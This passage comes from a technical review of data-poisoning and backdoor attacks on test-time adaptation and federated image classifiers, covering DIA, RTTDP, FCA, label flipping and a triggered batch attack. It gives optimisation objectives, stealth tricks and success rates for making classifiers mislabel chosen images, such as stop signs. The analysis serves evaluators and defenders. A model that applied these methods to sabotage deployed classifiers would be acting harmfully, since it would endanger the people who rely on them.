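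Their criteria also leave a large gap, because they forbid the attacker to monopolise the stream but set no other limit on the attacker's share. An attacker who supplies half of every batch therefore still counts as realistic. Nguyen and Nguyen's headline results, with success rates of around 90%, assume this half share, and success falls at smaller shares.

### What a trigger adds to the cost

A class-wise attacker doesn't have to add anything to the victim's image. If the attack targets stop signs, for example, they turn up in the traffic anyway, and any of them can be the victim's image. A sample-wise attacker has to put the trigger on the victim's image and also needs that image to land in the same batch as the attacker's own.

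Nguyen and Nguyen allow the trigger to be either a physical mark or one added upstream to digital content. They added the triggers to the test images in software and tested neither route. The triggers in their main experiments would also be hard to produce physically. A sticker on a road sign would not appear in all four corners of the image or cover the whole image with waves, and its appearance would change with distance, angle and light.

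The upstream route suits these triggers better, but an attacker who can alter the victim's image before it reaches the classifier may be able to cause a misclassification by ordinary evasion, without supplying any of the batch. A trigger could still be useful if the attacker can add only a fixed mark and never sees the rest of the image. Nguyen and Nguyen compare their attack with other attacks on adaptation, not with evasion, so their results don't show how often the extra effort is worthwhile.

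Getting into the right batch may take more work than placing the trigger. Suppose one in 10,000 of other users' images carries the sticker, and the attacker supplies half of every batch of 200. Only about 1% of batches will contain a marked image, so the attacker will send about 10,000 images for each marked one. If one image in eight shows a stop sign, a class-wise attacker with the same share will find targets in practically every batch. A sample-wise attacker who knows when the marked image will arrive might need only 100 well-timed images, but under the threat model they cannot see other users' inputs. They would have to learn the timing another way, such as by watching the road.

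This compares what the two aims require, not the measured effort of achieving them. None of the six attacks in the table is designed to push a chosen class towards a chosen label.

### Do shared adaptive services exist?

Most of these scenarios assume a classifier that adapts to inputs from several parties together. Nguyen and Nguyen assume a shared service and cite four earlier attack papers that consider the same scenario. The fact that researchers share this assumption does not show that operators run such services.

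None of the six threat models is based on a named service that adapts one model to different users' inputs. Cong and colleagues come closest, writing that autonomous driving and medical diagnosis already use TTA, but they name no deployed service, and their reference for driving is the research paper that introduced DUA. Hoang and colleagues cite OpenAI's developer documentation, but only to argue that commercial services keep their models secret. The citation is not evidence that any of those services adapts to its users' inputs. How common such adaptive services are remains an open question.

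Driving is an awkward example because a car that adapts its own classifier to its own camera has no other users, and an attacker could reach it only through things the camera sees. But the assumption doesn't require several customers. Nguyen and Nguyen note that the attacker's and the victim's inputs can come from the same account or device. A photo-sharing site that ran all its uploads through one adaptive classifier would fit, even though it would be the classifier's only customer.

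Not every attack needs a shared batch. Wu and colleagues point out that methods which adapt to each image separately, and so make independent predictions, avoid the risk they describe, though these methods are usually less accurate. TePA still damaged TTT and DUA, which both adapt to one image at a time, because their changes carried over to the next image. An evaluator therefore needs to ask the operator whose inputs share a batch and whose inputs the model has adapted to since its last reset.

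## How attacks without a trigger work

The most direct way to make a classifier mistake one class for another is to train it on wrong labels. Federated learning allows this because each participant trains the shared model on labelled data that nobody else sees. TTA uses no labels, so an attacker must change the model's predictions for other users with images alone. DIA, RTTDP and FCA each do this in a different way.

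### Label flipping in federated learning

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested a strictly class-wise attack called label flipping. They split a set of training images at random among 50 simulated participants. In each of 200 rounds, five participants received the shared model, trained it on their own images and returned the new parameters. The server then averaged the results. Malicious participants did the same, but first relabelled all their images of a source class as a target class, for example every dog as a cat. They didn't alter the images or the training software, and they didn't need to know anything about the model.

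The attack aimed to make the finished model misclassify ordinary photographs of dogs. Tolpegin and colleagues measured the effect by recall, the share of a class's test images that the model labels correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the source class lost, averaged over ten runs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Malicious participants | Dog → cat (CIFAR-10) | Trouser → dress (Fashion-MNIST) | Shirt → T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) |
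|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

When 40% of participants were malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. The fall was smaller because accuracy on other classes rose. Most of that rise probably came from cats, since a model that predicts "cat" more often gets more cats right. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily underestimate the attack.

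The attack was also selective between classes. In the experiments that measured this for dogs and cats, dogs lost 6.1 points of recall, cats gained 3.0, and the total for the other eight classes changed by 0.17. That total changed by at most 0.34 points for each of the six pairs of classes that Tolpegin and colleagues tried. Gains and losses can cancel in such a total, so it doesn't prove that each class's recall stayed the same. Recall also doesn't show which labels the misclassified dogs received, because a dog labelled "deer" lowers it as much as a dog labelled "cat".

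The random choice of participants helps explain why the damage grows so steeply. If five of the 50 participants are malicious, about 42% of rounds include at least one of them. If 20 are malicious, 93% of rounds do, and on average they supply two of the five results that the server averages. Rounds without malicious participants also repair the model. When the malicious participants stopped after round 75, the model recovered and usually ended up about as accurate as an unattacked model. When they started at round 75, the outcome depended heavily on whether the last round included one of them. Final recall for dogs was 57.5% if it did and 73.1% if it didn't.

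Tolpegin and colleagues found no pattern of classes being easier to flip when the model already confuses them. Their unattacked model labelled 200 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats and only 16 of the 1,000 aeroplanes as birds, yet aeroplanes often lost more recall under attack. This is partly because recall for dogs was only about 69% to begin with, so it had less room to fall. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes later attacks that choose the target class by how close its features are to those of the source class, on the reasoning that nearby classes are easier to merge. The two findings needn't conflict, because closeness in features and frequency of confusion are different measures.

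Later work has examined how easily the attack can be detected. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) analyses models that generate images of a requested class. As the poisoning level $\beta$ rises, the model's version of the target class becomes more like the source class, in proportion to $\beta$. The most natural warning sign, the distance between the model's version of the target class and the real one, grows only with $\beta^2$. Cutting $\beta$ from 20% to 5% would therefore reduce the damage to about a quarter but the warning sign to about a sixteenth. This result is for generators and may not hold exactly for classifiers. *AntiFLipper* (2025) adds that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size, so a server that only limits large updates may miss it.

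The threat that label flipping poses to real federated systems is less certain. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues question how well poisoning works in production systems with even simple defences, although they studied untargeted attacks. Scale also matters, because 10% of participants means five in Tolpegin and colleagues' simulation but 100,000 in a system with a million phones. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared seven types of model and found that, for the same total number of flipped labels, some coped better when a few participants flipped many labels and others when many participants flipped a few. The attacks in that study did not target particular classes.

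None of the papers that introduced the six TTA attacks compared earlier includes an equally strict class-wise experiment, so they do not establish how well a class-wise targeted attack works on TTA.

### DIA: planning for a model that will adapt

DIA, the attack by Wu and colleagues, was the first to show that a few malicious images can change a TTA model's answers on other images in the batch. It is an optimisation problem with two levels. At the outer level, the attacker chooses malicious images $X_{\text{mal}}$ to minimise an attack loss. At the inner level, the model adapts to the batch that contains them:

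$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta_A^*,\, \mu(B),\, \sigma^2(B),\, \theta_F\big), \qquad B = X_{\text{mal}} \cup X_{\text{benign}},$$

$$\theta_A^* = \arg\min_{\theta_A} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}\big(B;\, \theta_A,\, \mu(B),\, \sigma^2(B),\, \theta_F\big).$$

Here $\mu(B)$ and $\sigma^2(B)$ are the statistics the model recomputes on the batch, $\theta_A$ contains the parameters it adapts, and $\theta_F$ those that stay fixed. To give one image $x^*$ the label $t$, the attacker minimises the loss $-\log p_t(x^*)$, which is small when the adapted model gives $t$ a high probability. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker instead maximises the ordinary classification loss on all the benign images.

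To improve a malicious image, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each pixel affects the attack loss. Each pixel affects the loss through both the batch statistics and the adaptation step. The adaptation step is itself a gradient calculation, so working out its effect means differentiating a gradient, which is slow and can give inconsistent results. Wu and colleagues therefore recompute the statistics but treat the adapted parameters as unchanged, $\theta_A^* \approx \theta_A$, which reduces the problem to one level. This approximation worked about as well as the full calculation and sometimes better. With it, the attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator uses, provided that the model has batch normalisation.

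Wu and colleagues tested the single-image attack on 750 batches from each CIFAR set and 375 from ImageNet-C. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across six adaptation methods (TeBN, TENT and four kinds of pseudo-labelling).

| Dataset | Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 46–55% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83–93% |
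| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 26–47% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 72–94% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | almost 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 93–99% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% |

DIA's success rate was highest, or tied for highest, against TeBN in every row. TeBN only recomputes the statistics, so the attacker loses no accuracy by ignoring the gradient step that the other methods also take. That step reduced the attack's success by less than seven points on ImageNet-C with ten malicious images. Control over the shared statistics is therefore enough to produce most of DIA's effect.

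The table doesn't show that having more classes makes a model easier to attack, because the ImageNet-C model is also a different, deeper network, and the choice of network affects the success rate. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C and TeBN, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on a network with 28 batch normalisation layers but 79% of the time on one with 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that more of these layers give an attacker more to exploit.

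These rates also depend on the attacker being free to change the malicious images in any way. When Wu and colleagues limited changes to 8/255, the attack on ImageNet-C needed 32 malicious images to approach 100% success. They also tried disguising the changes as snow or fog. With 20 images altered by carefully chosen snow, the attack succeeded 64–68% of the time in batches of snowy images. The corresponding fog attack succeeded 72–84% of the time.

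The indiscriminate version raised TENT's error rate on other people's images from 10.5% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, and from 45.5% to 75.0% on ImageNet-C with 20. In the rerun by Rifat and colleagues described earlier, TENT's error rate on ImageNet-C rose by only eight points with 40 malicious images, but pixel changes were limited to 8/255. Both experiments used a ResNet-50 and severity 3, so the limit on pixel changes is the most likely reason for the difference. A tester should compare budgets before error rates, even when two papers use the same attack.

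### RTTDP: attacking without seeing other people's images

The attacker in RTTDP, by Su and colleagues, can't see the other images in the batch or the model's current parameters, so the attack needs substitutes for both.

The surrogate, the refreshed copy of the original model described earlier, replaces the current parameters. After each submission of images $A$, the attacker updates it by minimising

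$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} \frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(x)$ contains the probabilities the service returned, and $\hat p(x)$ contains the surrogate's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are the same.

Replacing the benign images is harder. The attacker could simply use clean images of their own and look for malicious images that spoil the surrogate's answers on those. Su and colleagues tried this and found that the malicious images ended up with features far from those of ordinary images, so the damage did not carry over well to other people's. They therefore make the surrogate's answers wrong on the malicious images themselves, while keeping the features of those images ordinary. For each image and each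 of $L$ layers, they summarise the features by a mean and a covariance (how the features vary together), before and after the alteration. The full objective is

$$\min_{A}\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(x) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu_l,\tilde\Sigma_l)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution, the tilde marks the altered image, and the weights $\lambda_l$ rise during the optimisation to enforce the constraint. (For brevity, the formula shows the penalty for a single image.)

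The reasoning is that if malicious images are statistically like everyone else's, a model that misclassifies the malicious images should also misclassify the others. This motivates the method but doesn't prove that it will work. Two sets of features can have the same mean and covariance and still differ in other ways, and Su and colleagues deliberately leave the final features unconstrained because those have to change for the model's prediction to change.

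The two attack losses suit different adaptation methods. The high-entropy loss spreads the probability evenly over the wrong classes, which makes the surrogate uncertain about the malicious images. These images produce large gradients in methods that minimise entropy, but a method can filter out uncertain images. The low-entropy loss avoids this filter by making the surrogate confident in a single wrong class. The attacker chooses that class for each true class with the mapping described earlier.

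The results on CIFAR-10-C largely fit this reasoning. The table shows error rates on other people's images when the malicious batches are spread evenly through the stream. TTAC aligns clusters of features, and ROID, like CoTTA, keeps a moving average of the model's weights.

| Method | No attack | Low-entropy loss | High-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
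| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 17.0% |
| Average | 18.3% | 35.6% | 36.3% |

The high-entropy loss does the most damage to TENT and RPL, which use uncertain images to adapt. EATA filters those images out, so the low-entropy loss damages it more. The average error rate under attack is about 36%, but the effect ranges from near-total failure for TENT to almost none for CoTTA and ROID. Without adaptation, the same network has an error rate of 43.8%, and only TENT, RPL and (under one loss) EATA did worse than that under attack.

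CoTTA didn't resist every attack on every dataset. On ImageNet-C, a plain attack that maximises the classification loss on the attacker's own images raised CoTTA's error rate from 62.5% to 72.4% when the malicious batches came in a burst. Su and colleagues' two losses raised it by only one to four percentage points.

The feature constraint matters most for the low-entropy loss. Across TENT, EATA and SAR on CIFAR-10-C, that loss produced the average error rate of 42% given earlier with the constraint, but only 20.0% without it, barely above the rate with no attack. The high-entropy loss reached 42.7% with the constraint and 38.1% without it. When the attacker used the original model instead of the refreshed surrogate, adding the constraint weakened the high-entropy attack, cutting the average error rate from 35.4% to 26.4%. A tester who tries only one version of RTTDP could therefore seriously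 underestimate the risk.

### FedPoisonTTP: the federated version

TTA can also run in a federated system. Each device, or client, adapts the shared model to its own unlabelled images and sends its update to a server, which combines the updates. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adapts RTTDP to this setting. The attacker alters images rather than labels, and the harm reaches other clients through the shared model.

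The attacker sees only the combined model that the server broadcasts each round, so the surrogate has to predict how the server will combine the updates. It averages recent changes to the shared model, subtracts an estimate of the attacker's own past contribution, and adds the effect of the candidate malicious update. The attacker corrects this prediction when the next broadcast arrives. The method otherwise follows RTTDP, with a similar feature constraint and versions of the same two losses.

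The main experiments had ten clients, five of them malicious, and the attacker altered half the images in each malicious client's batches. This is much more access than in the threat model Iftee and colleagues describe, where the attacker controls a single client. When the server used plain averaging and clients used TENT, accuracy at the honest clients fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. With CoTTA, it fell from 81.6% to 74.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.9% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100-C.

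In these experiments, CoTTA lost more accuracy than TENT, the reverse of Su and colleagues' result. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to CoTTA updating more parameters. However, honest clients using CoTTA also lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.5 on CIFAR-100-C when clients shared no updates, so malicious clients could not affect them. Something other than the attack must have caused those losses, perhaps differences between the images that the clients received. About half of CoTTA's loss on CIFAR-10-C may therefore not come from the spread of malicious updates. Without sharing, honest clients using TENT lost only 0.1 and 1.4 points, so TENT's large loss on CIFAR-100-C is better evidence that the attack spreads.

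### FCA: replacing labels with distances

In FCA, Rifat and colleagues use the positions of the images' features instead of the true labels that DIA needs. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features in the last layer before the output bunch tightly around one centre per class, the centres lie at equal distances from the overall mean, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. An image whose features move away from their centre is therefore more likely to be misclassified, and an attacker can measure that movement without knowing the true class.

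Write $h(x)$ for an image's features before the adaptation step and $h'(x)$ for its features afterwards. Let $c_{\hat y(x)}$ be the centre of the class that the model predicts for $x$, estimated from the batch, $\bar c$ the mean of all the features, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability of the predicted class. The attacker chooses changes to the malicious images that maximise

$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{benign}}} \Big[\, d\big(h(x), c_{\hat y(x)}\big) \;-\; d\big(h(x), \bar c\big) \;+\; \hat p(x)\, d\big(h(x), h'(x)\big) \Big],$$

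where $d$ is a distance based on the angle between two sets of features. The first term pushes each image away from its class centre, and the second pulls it towards the overall mean, where the classes are hard to tell apart. The third rewards any movement between the old features and the new ones, and counts confident predictions more heavily because they are more likely to be right.

With 20% of the batch malicious and a limit of 8/255, FCA raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 38.0%, compared with 33.6% for DIA with true labels. FCA's lead was just as large against TeBN, which takes no gradient step, so DIA's neglect of that step can't fully explain the difference. One possible reason is that maximising the classification loss wastes effort on images that are already misclassified, since making the classifier more confident in those errors still raises the loss. On CIFAR-100-C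 and ImageNet-C, the two attacks were about equally effective against TENT, with error rates of roughly 62% and 51% respectively.

On CIFAR-10-C with TENT, FCA's error rate rose with the attacker's share of the batch, from 24.8% when 5% of the batch was malicious to 30.0% at 10% and 48.2% at 40%.

Rifat and colleagues also tested the three terms separately on CIFAR-10-C with TENT. The first term alone gave an error rate of 20.9%, the second 23.0% and the third 33.1%. The third term therefore contributes most to the attack, and it uses classes only through the confidence weight. This may be why FCA still works when class centres are hard to estimate. On ImageNet, an image is usually the only member of its class in the batch and so is its own centre, which leaves the first term with little or no effect.

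### Why similar images move together

Changing the answer on one image can change the answers on images that resemble it, a form of spillover. The reason lies in how batch normalisation applies the shared statistics. Suppose malicious images change the mean in some channel from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. An image whose normalised value was $z$ now has

$$z' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,z - \frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sigma'}.$$

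The scale factor and the shift are the same for every image in the batch, so images with similar values move by similar amounts. In the earlier example with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, raising the last value to 16 lowered the normalised values of the second and third inputs but raised the first. An input with a value of 5.9 would have moved almost as far as the one with 6.

TENT's gradient step has the same form. It changes the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which the model applies to every image. The effect of methods that update other weights can't be described by one scale and one shift per channel, but these methods still make similar changes to images that the network responds to in similar ways. Images of the same class tend to have similar features in the later layers, so an attack that moves the prediction for one stop sign towards "speed limit 80" will tend to move the predictions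 for other stop signs the same way.

A shift in an image's scores matters to users only if it changes the predicted label, which depends on how close the image already was to the target label. Suppose a stop sign scores 1.0 higher for "stop" than for "speed limit 80", and the attack reduces that lead by 1.1, which changes its label. If the scores of other stop signs shift by the same amount, a sign with a lead of 0.8 will also change label, but one with a lead of 2.5 won't. A yield sign that looks a little like a speed limit sign might change too, so the affected images needn't include the whole class or be confined to it.

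An attacker may be able to avoid spillover. A network has many channels, so an attacker with enough malicious images can look for changes that add up on the target and cancel out on other images. Wu and colleagues' accuracy-preserving version of DIA relies on this.

Nguyen and Nguyen claim that similar benign images change along with attacked ones, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their derivation shows that malicious images can influence other images, similar or not, through the shared mean and variance. They also show that the mix of predicted labels on CIFAR-10-C develops spikes under FCA, and under their own attack when they optimise it only for success. This is evidence of side effects, but it doesn't identify which images changed. Those images might resemble the targets, or they might already have been close to the spiking label.

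The indiscriminate versions of DIA, RTTDP and FCA don't settle the question, because they are designed to degrade predictions on every image. Label flipping provides some evidence that an attack can be confined to the chosen classes. Tolpegin and colleagues used it to change the answers for one class through weights that all classes share, and saw little net change in the eight classes outside the chosen pair. But honest participants kept supplying correct labels for those eight classes, and a TTA model receives no such labels.

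An evaluator could test Nguyen and Nguyen's claim directly by running DIA's single-image attack on CIFAR-10-C, sorting the other benign images by how close their features are to the target's, and comparing the model's predictions for them with its predictions for the same batch without the attack. If the claim is right, predictions should switch to the target label more often for images whose features are closer to the target's.

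## How a triggered attack works on a clean model

Ordinary backdoor attacks interfere with a model's training so that it responds to a trigger. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker can't interfere with training, so the attack has to make the model respond to the trigger within a shared batch.

### Backdoors from training

BadNets, the first backdoor attack, used a patch as its trigger. As *DeBackdoor* (2025) explains, the attacker adds the patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target label. Write $A(x)$ for the marked version of an image, $t$ for the target label, $C$ for the untouched training examples and $P$ for the images the attacker has marked. The developer then unknowingly trains the model to minimise

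$$\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in P}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A(x)),\,t\big).$$

The first sum trains the model on its ordinary task, and the second trains it to output $t$ when the patch is present. The false labels make the second task easy to learn. If stop signs, yield signs and no-entry signs all carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit 80", the sticker is the only feature that explains the label. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes this "dirty-label" poisoning as the most common approach, although some attackers change the model's parameters or structure directly. With either method, the backdoor works on a marked image regardless of what else is in the batch.

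Some attacks need no access to training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites AnyDoor, which uses one perturbation to trigger chosen behaviour in models that handle several kinds of data. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) presents BADAAS, a wrapper that exploits the deployed model's existing biases by applying a fixed transformation to an input. Both attacks leave the model unchanged and work only by altering the victim's own input, so they closely resemble evasion attacks. Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger, by contrast, needs the attacker's other images in the batch.

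### A backdoor through unlabelled data

An attacker who can't supply false labels can sometimes rely on the labels a model assigns to its own training examples. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an attack that poisoned only unlabelled examples, at a rate of 0.2%, and succeeded 97% of the time.

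Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors without labelled training data. The victim takes a clean pretrained model and adapts it offline to a dataset of unlabelled images from a new setting. The attacker supplies that dataset but has no access to the pretrained model and doesn't know which adaptation method the victim will use.

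The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. To make a sticker trigger the label "speed limit 80", the attacker would put it on photographs of real "speed limit 80" signs. The model will probably classify most of these correctly. It then trains on its own predictions, and so learns to associate everything in the photographs, including the sticker, with that label. If the sticker were on stop signs instead, the model would learn to associate it with "stop".

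The trigger also has to be something the pretrained network already detects, because models learn new features poorly through unsupervised adaptation. Sheng and colleagues tried two triggers. One is a picture of Hello Kitty blended into each image. The other is a perturbation that they optimised on a separate model to push most images towards the target class.

Both triggers were tested on two adaptation methods, SHOT and NRC. SHOT trains the model on pseudo-labels and pushes its predictions to be confident and varied. NRC trains the model to give images with similar features the same label. The table gives average success rates on marked images that the victim held back from adaptation. The three datasets contain pictures in different styles or from different cameras.

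| Dataset | Adaptation method | Blended picture | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | SHOT | 47.8% | 81.6% |
| Office | NRC | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| OfficeHome | SHOT | 80.8% | 75.8% |
| OfficeHome | NRC | 86.9% | 48.6% |
| miniDomainNet | SHOT | 45.2% | 77.5% |
| miniDomainNet | NRC | 50.3% | 51.4% |

Average accuracy on unmarked images never fell by more than 1.3 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack. The attacker also doesn't need true labels to choose which images to mark. When Sheng and colleagues used the public model CLIP to predict the classes, the optimised trigger's success rate with SHOT on OfficeHome was 90.7%, higher than with true labels. This is probably because an attacker using CLIP can also mark images from other classes that CLIP identifies as possible members of the target class, which gives the attacked model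 more marked examples.

The main results don't include success rates for models adapted to clean data. This omission matters most for the optimised trigger, because an image pattern built to fool one model may partly fool another without any backdoor. Sheng and colleagues argue that such patterns transfer poorly between architectures, but the missing rates would have shown how much of the attack's success came from poisoning. The attacker also controls the whole dataset in most of their experiments.

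This backdoor falls between BadNets and an attack on TTA. The victim receives a clean model, and the attacker supplies no false labels during adaptation, but a long period of training still embeds the trigger in the parameters. TTA offers much less opportunity for this, since a method like TENT takes one small step per batch. Sheng and colleagues remark that online adaptation makes backdoors harder to plant.

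### Rehearsing the attack on simulated batches

Nguyen and Nguyen avoid that difficulty by not trying to teach the model a lasting association. Their attacker looks for changes to their own images that will make the model respond to the trigger while those images are in the batch. The attacker can't see the real batch, so they practise on imitations of it, using their own images and a copy of the original model. Each round has three steps:

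1. The attacker draws a random batch from their own images and divides it into three roles. Victim images get the trigger. Support images get the perturbations that the attacker is designing, a separate one for each image. Benign images stay unaltered and stand in for other people's.
2. The attacker runs the original model on the whole batch, with normalisation statistics computed from that batch, and calculates one loss for success and another for stealth.
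3. The attacker adjusts the perturbations on the support images and cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the budget.

The experiments use 500 rounds. In each round, 5% to 20% of the images are victims and 40% to 60% are support images, with both shares chosen at random, and the rest are benign. The roles change from round to round, so every image serves as a support image at some point and ends up with its own perturbation. The attacker then submits all the perturbed images. None of them carries the trigger, so the deployed model never receives a marked example from the attacker. In BadNets and the attack by Sheng and colleagues, the model learns from marked examples.

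Let $V$, $S$ and $B$ be the victim, support and benign images before any changes, and let $\hat V$ and $\hat S$ be the marked victims and the perturbed support images. Write $p(x \mid \text{batch})$ for the probabilities the original model gives image $x$ in a particular batch, and $p_t$ for the probability of the target label. Averaged over images, the attack loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\frac{1}{|\hat V|}\sum_{x\in\hat V}\log p_t\big(x \mid \hat V\cup\hat S\cup B\big).$$

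It is small when the marked images get the target label with high probability. The stealth loss compares each benign image's probabilities in two versions of the batch, one without the attack and one with it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p\big(x \mid V\cup S\cup B\big)\,\Big\|\,p\big(x \mid \hat V\cup\hat S\cup B\big)\Big).$$

Suppose the model gives a benign image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without the attack. If the attack changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the predicted label stays the same and the image adds 0.03 to the sum. If it changes them to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the label changes and the image adds 0.37.

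The stealth loss works image by image, so it rises even when changed labels cancel out in the totals. This makes it stricter than Nguyen and Nguyen's stated aim requires. Unlike the loss in the stealthy version of DIA, it can be computed without true labels.

The rehearsal helps only if the attacker's images resemble everyone else's, and its proportions should also be realistic. In the main experiments, the attacker supplies half the batch, and marked images make up 9% of the other half. That is 4.5% of the whole batch, slightly below the range used in rehearsal.

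### How a perturbation reaches someone else's answer

A perturbation on a support image can lower the attack loss only if it changes the model's output on other images. In the original model, the only route is through the shared mean and variance. An earlier derivation gave the effect of input $j$ on the normalised value of input $i$ as $-(1+z_i z_j)/(m\sigma)$. Putting this into the chain rule for one channel of one layer gives the effect of a perturbation $\delta_j$ on the attack loss:

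$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \delta_j} = -\frac{1}{m\sigma}\left[\sum_{i\in\hat V}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial z_i} \;+\; z_j\sum_{i\in\hat V} z_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial z_i}\right]\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \delta_j}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Changing a pixel changes the support image's value $h_j$ in the channel. That shifts the mean and variance, which shift the normalised value $z_i$ of every marked image and so change the loss. The first sum in the brackets measures how the loss changes when all the marked images' values move up or down together. The second measures how it changes when they spread out or move closer together. Both sums are the same for every support image, so the attacker can coordinate many small perturbations to push the statistics in one direction.

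The formula here differs from the derivation by Wu and colleagues, whose first line is right but whose second has a minus where there should be a plus. In the earlier example with four inputs, that error would make the fourth input's effect on the third four times too small.

The formula shows how support images affect marked images, but not why unmarked images should be spared. Batch normalisation applies the same scale and shift to every image in the batch, so any difference in effect has to come from the images' own feature values. Suppose the trigger gives marked images a normalised value of 3 in some channel, while a typical unmarked image has 0.5. If the attacker's images reduce the batch's standard deviation by a third without changing the mean, the marked value rises from 3 to 4.5 and the unmarked value only from 0.5 to 0.75. With many such channels, the attacker could move marked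 images a long way and unmarked ones much less. This mechanism is plausible but not measured, because Nguyen and Nguyen don't analyse which channels respond to their triggers.

### The conflict between success and stealth

Lowering one loss tends to raise the other. Nguyen and Nguyen found that the gradients of the two losses opposed each other, with a negative cosine between them, in 99.9% of steps. This is unsurprising because the stealth loss is lowest when benign predictions look as they would without an attack, so its gradient tends to undo the changes that make the attack work.

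Let $a$ be the gradient of the attack loss and $c$ the gradient of the stealth loss. The attacker moves the perturbations by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is the chosen direction and $\eta$ the step size. For a small step, the attack loss falls by about $\eta\, a^\top d$ and the stealth loss by about $\eta\, c^\top d$.

If the attack gradient is $a=(1,0)$ and the stealth gradient is $c=(-0.6,\,0.8)$, the simplest compromise is to add them, which gives $(0.4,\,0.8)$ and keeps only 0.4 of the attack component. That component falls without limit as the stealth gradient gets longer. If the stealth gradient were twice as long, the sum would be $(-0.2,\,1.6)$ and the step would make the attack less effective. Standard methods for training a model on several tasks handle conflicts more carefully, but they generally treat the tasks as equals. Nguyen and Nguyen reject equal treatment because a stealthy attack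 that fails is worthless to the attacker.

They instead use a trust region, a limited zone around the attack gradient from which the attacker must choose $d$. With a radius of 0.5, no permitted direction can differ from $(1,0)$ by more than 0.5, so its attack component is at least 0.5 however large the stealth gradient is. Within the region, the attacker solves

$$\max_{d}\ \min\big(a^\top d,\; c^\top d\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert d-a\rVert_M \le \gamma\,\lVert a\rVert_2 .$$

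Nguyen and Nguyen write the objective as the worst case over all weighted averages of $a$ and $c$, which is equivalent. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in the experiments. The objective improves whichever loss is doing worse, so it doesn't itself favour the attack. The attack gets priority only because the region is centred on $a$.

The subscript $M$ means that distance costs more in some directions than in others:

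$$\lVert v\rVert_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}, \qquad M = I+\lambda\, u u^\top, \qquad \lambda=\kappa\,(1-\cos(a,c)).$$

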